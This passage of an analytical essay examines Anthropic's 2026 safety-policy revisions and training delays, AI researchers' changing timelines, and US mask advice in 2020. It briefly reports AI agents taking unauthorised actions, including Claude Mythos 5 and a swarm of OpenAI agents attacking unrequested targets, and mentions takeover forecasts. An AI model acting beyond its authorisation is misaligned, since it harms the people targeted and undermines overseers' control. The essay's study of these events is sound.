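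The July 2026 revision shows how much can depend on wording. Anthropic now considers the automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Suppose human researchers are running out of ideas, so that progress without AI's help would have fallen to half its old speed, and AI brings it back to the old speed. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met under the July wording because the overall pace hasn't risen.

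Anthropic's reason is sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement and a steady pace may never accelerate. A company that could never correct a bad test might have to stop work on a harmless model, or carry on with a dangerous one. Still, it could correct its tests and keep the benefit of having made a promise. For example, it could report whether each new model would have crossed the old threshold as well as the new one, or apply new wording only to models it hasn't yet begun to train.

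By analogy with the martingale property, anyone who expects a promise to be weaker by the time it matters should treat it as weaker today. Before 2026, Anthropic's revisions added thresholds as well as removing duties, so a reader in 2024 had no strong reason to expect the company to drop its promise to pause. A reader of the 2026 version has more reason to be sceptical.

The new policy does include some duties that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and discuss certain internal models within 30 days of deciding that they pose significant extra risks. One critic has accused it of missing that deadline, in *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*. But if Anthropic missed the deadline, it would only have to publish late, whereas the old policy was supposed to stop a model if its safeguards were inadequate.

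### The forecasts behind the revisions

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider.

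A reader's comment under StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, puts rough numbers on this argument. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 points. We can add the possibility that the rivals stop too. If a joint pause has a 90% chance of ending well, and q is the probability that rivals would follow, then stopping has a chance of

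0.9 × q + 0.6 × (1 − q)

of ending well, which is better than 80% only if q is above two-thirds. A company that put q at 70% in 2023 and at 50% in 2026 should have made the promise and then withdrawn it, without ever changing its mind about how dangerous AI is. The weak point is the gap between 80% and 60%, because the company is grading itself. If every developer believes that it is the careful one, none of them will stop.

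The 2023 forecast about rivals was partly right, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar safety frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still argues that competitors copy responsible practices, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. But a company gives up much less by writing a safety framework than by halting its most valuable project. That difference was as clear in 2023 as in 2026, and a forecaster should have given it a lot of weight.

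The forecast about governments is harder to judge. Less than four months after Anthropic cited the lack of regulation, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. This shows that expecting governments not to intervene was also risky, although the restrictions were not the effective regulation the company had in mind.

Anthropic also withdrew the promise because of a situation that, it wrote, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It could instead have kept the promise and added an exception, such as the right to end a pause once a rival with weaker safeguards released a comparable model. Observers could then have checked whether a rival had done so.

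There is better evidence that Anthropic underestimated how hard it would be to measure dangerous abilities. The company had planned to decide in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous, and to keep a fixed margin of safety between its current models and each threshold. In 2024 it dropped the fixed tests because its most accurate ones changed too often, and the fixed margin because the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough". By 2026 it couldn't give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests or the safeguards, and it admitted that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". To its credit, Anthropic published these admissions, and any other company that set specific thresholds in 2023 would probably have had the same trouble.

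The forecasts of danger were wrong in both directions. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model with the self-replication abilities it had worried about in 2023 wouldn't need the stronger safeguards, so that threshold had been too cautious. In 2026 events moved faster than it had planned for. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The July policy's threshold is near the middle of that range. Anthropic may therefore have been close to one of its most serious thresholds less than nine months after it stopped promising to pause there if its safeguards weren't ready.

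### The delay of November 2026

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was insisting its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The company used the pause to improve its monitoring and its closed test environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way for the whole industry to slow down together. The dates suggest that Anthropic had already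 slowed some of its work while telling the public it didn't need to.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that companies had to slow the improvement of AI. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises his two reasons as being that AI systems were now helping to build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei also argued that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. That view is reasonable, and it is the best argument for the kind of promise Anthropic made in 2023, which would have applied only once models became dangerous. Anthropic had already withdrawn that promise by the time Amodei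 thought companies should slow down.

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. It calls this wait an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

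Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it harder to interpret than the summer's pause, which followed two known events. Nothing suggests that either condition in the February policy had been met, so the delay belongs in the third row of the table above. This fits his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it had at the time. He didn't say what the standard was, so when pretraining starts in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company has met it or the delay has simply ended.

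The delay doesn't contradict the February policy. Anthropic can delay without having promised to, and since April it had said it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy didn't cover. But Amodei's essay shows how little the remaining promises require. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One of Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay depends on clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, which Anthropic will almost never have if he is right. The other depends on strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards.

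Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he made a new promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That condition is a belief, so only Anthropic can know whether it has been met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs, but doesn't really argue for it. Without that argument, it is hard to guess what would change Amodei's mind.

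### How little the delay may change

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Both claims can be true. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over a rival, so the delay could considerably weaken Anthropic's position. But dangerous capabilities would still arrive at nearly the same time, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving methods and using existing models during the delay, and its rivals haven't stopped.

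The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland expects that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait would gain far less than the "extra year or two" Amodei wrote about in September. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so any mistake in it would affect both sets of figures.

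Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland thinks the wait is good practice for longer ones, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, a six-week wait is far too short. Amodei could reply that the wait was meant to improve one model's security and alignment, which more than 100 extra people might do in that time, whether or not it delays superintelligence.

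Commercial motives could also explain the call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would benefit the leader more than its rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the second essay, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost it much. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay also proposed new laws.

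Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A third reply was that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. The staff transfers are better evidence of real concern than the postponed start date, because Anthropic loses the work of more than 100 people who were making models more capable, even if it had never planned to start before January.

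## AI researchers who revised their timelines in public

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had been wrong about how soon AI could become smarter than people. He and several other researchers said publicly that their forecasts had changed, and some gave dates. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic changed what they proposed or promised, outsiders had to guess at the forecasts behind the changes.

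### What Hinton and Bengio said in 2023

Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. A few days later he wrote on Twitter that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

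One of his reasons was the speed of progress, especially GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he said, as quoted in AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. "Take the difference and propagate forwards." He had also come to suspect that language models, which he had thought useful but inferior to people, might in some ways work better than the brain. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* dates this change to 2022, so GPT-4 can't have prompted it, though it may have strengthened his new view.

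The extrapolation was crude. It used a single five-year period in which companies had also spent more and more on computing power, and it would fail if that spending stopped growing. Hinton's old forecast had probably been out of date for a while before he dropped it, since some of the evidence was older than his announcement. GPT-3, the forerunner of GPT-4, came out in mid-2020. By that November the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was giving a 50% chance that AI would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

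Bengio's change was similar but vaguer. In March 2023 he and more than 1,000 other experts signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research. Fortune (2023) reported that in May he called competition among tech companies "unhealthy". In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within years or decades. The two forecasts overlap, so an arrival in 2050, for example, would fit both.

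Bengio, like Hinton, was surprised by how much the new chatbots could do, but he also worried that nobody knew how to control such machines. In a remark quoted by CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he explained that developers give a neural network experience rather than deciding how it will behave in each situation, and "then you get what you get". This had been true of neural networks for decades, so it wasn't new evidence, but it became urgent once he thought machines as capable as people might arrive before anyone knew how to control them.

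LeCun knew the field as well as the researchers who revised their timelines, saw the same models, and wasn't alarmed. His employer, Meta, had a stake in AI, but so did Google, where Hinton had been working. GPT-4 was strong evidence of progress, but experts could still disagree about where it was heading.

### Their views since then

CNN reported in August 2025 that Hinton was still saying 5 to 20 years. His range had moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, but he could have given both without changing his mind. Someone who sees a 6% chance of such an AI arriving in any year that begins without one will put the odds at even within about 11 years, and will give the same answer two years later if none has arrived. This works only if the news in between was neutral on balance, which is a little odd for two such eventful years. Hinton had also become more hopeful about how people might survive superintelligence,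 suggesting that developers give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child.

Bengio became more hopeful too, for a different reason. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed building AI that tries to understand the world but has no goals of its own, and using it to monitor AI agents, which do pursue goals. He has since extended the design and now believes it could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. Critics reply that the method may not be as sound in practice and could arrive too late because the leading companies are moving so fast.

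Meanwhile he became more critical of those companies. He called it absurd that they were racing to have untrustworthy models design their own successors. On 8 October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Bengio's greater hope about the technology is consistent with his greater hostility to the companies, because leaving them makes more sense when there is somewhere better to work. He could have changed his advice for this reason without changing his forecast. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing his design and could hire some of the people who leave. If the critics are right about the timing, though, those people would give up their influence over the most capable models for a project that finishes too late.

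### Surveys of AI researchers

Two famous scientists may not be typical of their field. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar because "every task" includes physical work.

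| Survey | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the date by which surveyed AI researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task. That date moved one year earlier in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the about fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys.

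Some respondents were instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. Their 50% date fell from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably also do every job, so the two questions should get similar answers, but in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers depend on the framing, and says the project therefore keeps all its framings and asks almost identical questions in each survey. This consistency makes the change between surveys more trustworthy than either date, because a wording that adds decades to the answer in one survey probably does the same in the next.

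Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the respondents changed more than the questions did. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. Suppose that researchers from the original two gave an average date of 2060 in both years, and that the newcomers gave 2040 and made up two-thirds of the 2023 sample. The average would then have fallen to about 2047 without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts compared the people who replied in 2023 with those who didn't, which can show whether the sample was typical that year but not what the newcomers would have said a year earlier.

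Asking the same people again avoids this problem but usually yields far fewer answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included a small panel of respondents from the 2016 survey. The panel's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change wasn't statistically significant.

The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was probably real, since answers to both versions of the question moved earlier, as did the expected dates of many narrower milestones. But the change in probability was smaller than 13 years suggests. The 2022 survey gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the chance by 2047 was already about 33%, and the 2023 survey raised it to 50%. A sound forecaster who starts at 33% can have up to a two in three chance of reaching 50% at some point.

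In 2024, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title includes the words "sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest comparable survey, from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

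Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the combined chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

This survey's date of 2050 is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, but the gap may reflect differences between the surveys rather than slightly greater scepticism among experts. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, and the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after the event. The newer definition of AGI, which should by itself lead to an earlier date, looks easier to meet because it covers only non-physical occupations and allows the AI to cost up to five times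 as much as a human worker.

The institute had also asked 264 of the same experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. Although participants had seen the same nine months of news, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

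### The AI Futures Project's dates

Survey totals hide how individual forecasts change. The AI Futures Project publishes its members' forecasts by name, with dates and reasons, so readers can follow each person's changes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027.

The table lists some forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

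| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Median date for AGI | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kokotajlo | About 2070 | None on record |
| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | About 2050 | None on record |
| 2021 | Lifland | 2060 | Thought people in AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | Lifland | About 2050 | Had underestimated progress on two tests of AI |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028, up from 2027 | A colleague's argument about the gap between tests and real work |
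| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Results of two new forecasting models |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to a model; signs that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results of a rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding; impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 |
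| April 2026 | Lifland | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Between 2018 and early 2020, Kokotajlo's probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose only from 30% to 40%. The 20-year fall in his median over that period is the project's own rough reconstruction from that single probability. Measured as the squared change in probability, the movement was 0.1², or 0.01. A rational person at 30% should expect total movement equal to their initial uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, before the question is settled, so his revision was about a twentieth of the expected total.

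A median can move that far because a wide distribution puts very little probability on any one year. In 2021 Lifland gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. That left only 17 percentage points for the 40 years in between, or about four points a decade, so evidence that lowered his 2060 probability by four points would have pushed his median back by ten years. Expected dates can move even further, as in the earlier example of the researcher and the dead end.

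The distributions are still very wide. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. But much of the probability now falls within a few years, so a small shift in the median can reflect a large change of belief. If someone puts ten percentage points on each of the next five years, moving their median by one year takes as much evidence as Kokotajlo's 20-year shift did.

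Newspapers made these changes look larger by comparing different statistics. The group's mode, the single most likely year, was 2027, and its members' medians were later. Suppose someone puts 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% each on 2029 and 2030, and the rest on later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. A reporter who took the mode from an old article and the median from a new one would report a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

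According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the most likely date in the group's old forecast with output from its new model. They were right that the group's dates had moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030.

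Three months later the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that new models were completing longer coding tasks than expected. Both forecasters concluded that the length of these tasks was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers, from three years of human work to one, citing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. That is a large change to base on an impression of one model, although the task-length figures also suggested faster progress.

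Because the group had put numbers in its scenario, it could check its predictions against what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) found that the measurable trends were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories had already given 75% in February. The grade therefore depended partly on the method, and the group was grading its own predictions.

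### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the group concluded that AI was speeding up its own development much more than expected. Using METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had raised the pace of AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%. The group also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

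This was a bigger change of belief than the 20-year fall in Kokotajlo's median. In August, even his version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at less than 4%. An update that large needs very reliable evidence. Suppose that METR's report would have pointed to such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Someone who started at 4% should then have risen only to 25%. To think the speed-up more likely than not, they would have to believe that METR reports a speed-up that isn't real less than about 3% of the time, which is hard to justify when METR describes its own figures as rough.

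The group instead decided that its model had been wrong and began looking for the faulty assumptions. This was reasonable, because the 4% came from the model and the group had always allowed for errors in it. The revision was therefore partly an admission that the forecast had been poor. Lifland and colleagues supported the revision with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on METR's estimate or on figures that Anthropic's staff reported about their own work, so the extrapolations aren't independent checks.

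Other people changed their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also describes many sceptics. An observer should count these revisions as reactions to one surprise, and a correction by METR could reverse several of them at once.

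### What leaving a job can show

Hinton's warning carried extra weight because he left Google to make it, and people who only pretend to be worried rarely give up a senior job. But resigning is weaker evidence of sincerity when the person has less to lose. Hinton was 75 and said it was time to retire, according to TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023). WHDH reported that he had also spoken publicly about AI's potential for harm before he left, so he hadn't needed to resign in order to speak.

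Geoffrey Hinton's statements on leaving Google suggest that his warnings about AI were sincere. In a post reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he denied having left to criticise Google and said that it had "acted very responsibly", which doesn't sound like someone with a grudge. He told the BBC that his praise for the company would be more credible if he didn't work there. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work. Few people would invent a danger that made their greatest achievement look like a mistake, although it is flattering to believe that one's invention could change the fate of humanity.

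Bengio had less to lose by signing an open letter, since he was a university professor and more than a thousand others signed it. But he had no AI company shares or products to protect with his warnings, which reflected badly on his own field.

Hinton's and Kokotajlo's departures don show that their dates are right. A researcher who sincerely expects dangerous AI within 20 years will leave their job whether it is 10 years away or 100. The departure is evidence about the date only because it makes it more likely that the researcher is reporting an honest expert opinion. Hinton's earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years was presumably just as honest, and so were Kokotajlo's medians of 2050, 2027 and 2030, which can't all be good guides to when AGI will arrive.

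Only scored forecasts can show who was accurate, and scores on short-term questions may not settle whose date is right. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for AI than those who expected it later. But someone can expect rapid progress on the tests and still give a late date because they think the tests are a poor guide to how close such AI is. Hinton's 2023 range runs to 2043, and he gave no exact test for "smarter than people". The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher will be much easier to check at the end of 2027, though it doesn't apply if companies or governments deliberately slow down first.

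## Advice on face masks in 2020

In early 2020, American health officials reversed their advice on face masks within five weeks. Scientists later ran large trials of masks, and people now use those trials to attack or defend the officials, although none had reported results when the advice changed. AI researchers may likewise have to wait years to learn whether the dates in their revised forecasts are right.

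### What officials said

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, asked Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the virus, but that if health workers couldn't get them, "it puts them and our communities at risk". People had been stocking up, and CBS News' *Amid Growing Coronavirus Concerns, US Surgeon General Wants Americans To Stop Buying* describes his message as a response to the shortages. According to 10News, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was then recommending masks for people with symptoms and those caring for them.

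On 3 April the CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* advised people to cover their faces in grocery stores, pharmacies and other places where it was hard to keep their distance. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called this a reversal. Adams changed his advice to match, but Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) reported that his earlier remarks went viral in the following weeks.

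The World Health Organization (WHO) followed two months later, on 5 June. Its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) recommended that governments encourage the public to wear masks in certain settings where the virus was spreading widely. But it also stated that mask-wearing by healthy people was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence".

### Three reasons

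| Reason | Adams, 29 February | CDC, 3 April | WHO, 5 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers need the supply | Given | Given, for medical masks | Given, for medical masks |
| Good trial evidence is lacking | Not given; he said masks were "not effective" | Not given | Given |
| People without symptoms spread the virus | Not given | The main reason | One of several |

Adams acknowledged the mask shortage in his tweet. His mistake was to add a claim about effectiveness that he didn't need. Suppose that masks, if they work, halve the wearer's risk, and that in a given week a nurse has a 1 in 20 chance of catching the virus and a shopper has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Giving masks to 1,000 nurses would then prevent 25 infections, while giving them to 1,000 shoppers would prevent about half of one. If masks don't work, it makes no difference who gets them. The case for saving masks for nurses is therefore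 sound however uncertain officials are about whether masks work, and it is strongest if they work well.

Adams also claimed more than anybody knew. *A Failure to Communicate*, a 2021 analysis of American public messaging, points out that there was limited evidence either way. A week after Adams's tweet, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said that masks wouldn't protect the public as much as people thought. That claim was easier to defend because it could be true even if masks did some good.

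The third reason, spread by people without symptoms, first appeared in April. The CDC listed seven recent studies in support of its new advice, all of them about how the virus spread and none a trial of masks. It could change its advice without new evidence about masks because it already believed that a mask on a sick person protected others, an effect known as source control. The old advice, that people with symptoms should wear masks, would be enough if only they spread the virus. But if a third of infections come from people who feel well, the old advice does nothing about that third, because those people don't know they should wear a mask. If everyone wore masks and this stopped half of those infections, it would prevent a sixth of the total.

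The first study on the CDC's list, a report of a case in Germany, appeared online in January, before Adams's tweet. But the agency's own report on a nursing home in Washington state came out on 27 March, and a study from Singapore on 1 April, two days before the new advice. One early case shows that people without symptoms can spread the virus, while several studies from different places suggest that this is common enough to matter. The CDC could reasonably say that it had new evidence, though it could have prepared for this possibility in February.

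WHO was less persuaded by the same kind of evidence. It cited a Chinese study in which 9 of 63 infected people without symptoms had passed the virus on, and another that found no infections among 91 contacts of 9 such people. It still thought most transmission came from people with symptoms. *Post-COVID-19 WHO Reform* attributes the change in mask policies to evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but WHO also cited observational studies of mask use, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of physical distancing.

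WHO declined to recommend masks before June 2020 partly because it lacked evidence from randomised trials in communities, according to Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*. There was still no such trial on Covid when WHO changed its position in June, so the lack of trials can't explain the change. The older trials that WHO cited, in American university residences, suggested that masks might reduce flu-like illness but found no effect on laboratory-confirmed flu. WHO must have decided either that weaker evidence was now strong enough or that it needed less evidence.

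### Cloth instead of surgical masks

The CDC got around the shortage by recommending cloth coverings, which people could make at home. It still wanted surgical masks and N95 respirators, which filter finer particles, kept for health workers, so Adams's request that people stop buying medical masks still applied after the reversal.

Even Adams's claim about effectiveness doesn't strictly contradict the April advice, because he was talking about catching the virus and the CDC was mainly talking about passing it on. But few people would have noticed the distinction, especially as cloth usually filters less well than a medical mask. WHO reported that fabrics stopped between 0.7% and 60% of particles in tests, while medical masks had to stop at least 95% of droplets. People who heard in February that masks were useless, and in April that they should make one from household materials, had good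 reason to be confused.

Governments with access to the same research made different choices. Almost everyone in Hong Kong had worn masks since January, according to *Face masks and COVID-19*, a December 2020 article that argues for masks despite imperfect evidence. Bangladesh's government strongly recommended them from early April. Denmark's authorities did not recommend them to the public in April or May, which allowed Danish researchers to run a trial.

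### The trials came later

The Danish researchers recruited participants from 3 April, the day of the CDC's new advice, to 2 June, three days before WHO's. They published the results on 18 November in *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures* (Bundgaard, Bundgaard et al.). They had randomly assigned 6,024 adults to receive either 50 surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or no mask advice. After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8%) and 53 in the other group (2.1%) had caught the virus. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase.

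Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, called the trial well powered, meaning large enough to detect a real effect. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* replies that it was too small. Whether it was large enough depends on the size of the effect. Bundgaard and colleagues calculated that they needed 4,636 people for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of infections, and 4,862 completed the study. By the same formula, they would have needed about 35,000 to detect a reduction of one-fifth. The trial also tested only whether masks protected the wearer. Fewer than 5% of other Danes wore masks, so it couldn't measure source control (whether masks keep infected wearers from spreading the virus), which was the CDC's reason for changing its advice.

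Abaluck and colleagues randomised 600 whole villages in Bangladesh, with 342,183 adults, so that their trial could capture both effects. In half the villages, the researchers gave out free masks, enlisted local leaders as role models and sent people to markets and mosques to remind others to wear them. Mask-wearing was 42.3% in those villages, compared with 13.3% in the others. About 9% fewer people there had symptoms and a positive blood test for the virus, with a plausible range from almost no reduction to 18%. The reduction was 11% in villages that received surgical masks and about 6% in those that received cloth masks, though the cloth mask data were also compatible with no effect.

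*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* (Chikina, Pegden and Recht, 2022) found almost as many cases in the mask villages (1,086) as in the others (1,106). The rates differed because the trial had enrolled 170,497 people in the mask villages and 156,938 in the others. Staff knew which villages were getting masks when they asked households to take part, and they recorded more households as absent where they had no masks to offer. If the extra people enrolled in the mask villages were healthier than average, or less likely to report symptoms, masks would look more effective than they were. The trial's 9% reduction in illness is hard to trust when enrolment was 9% higher in the mask villages, though this doesn't show that masks failed.

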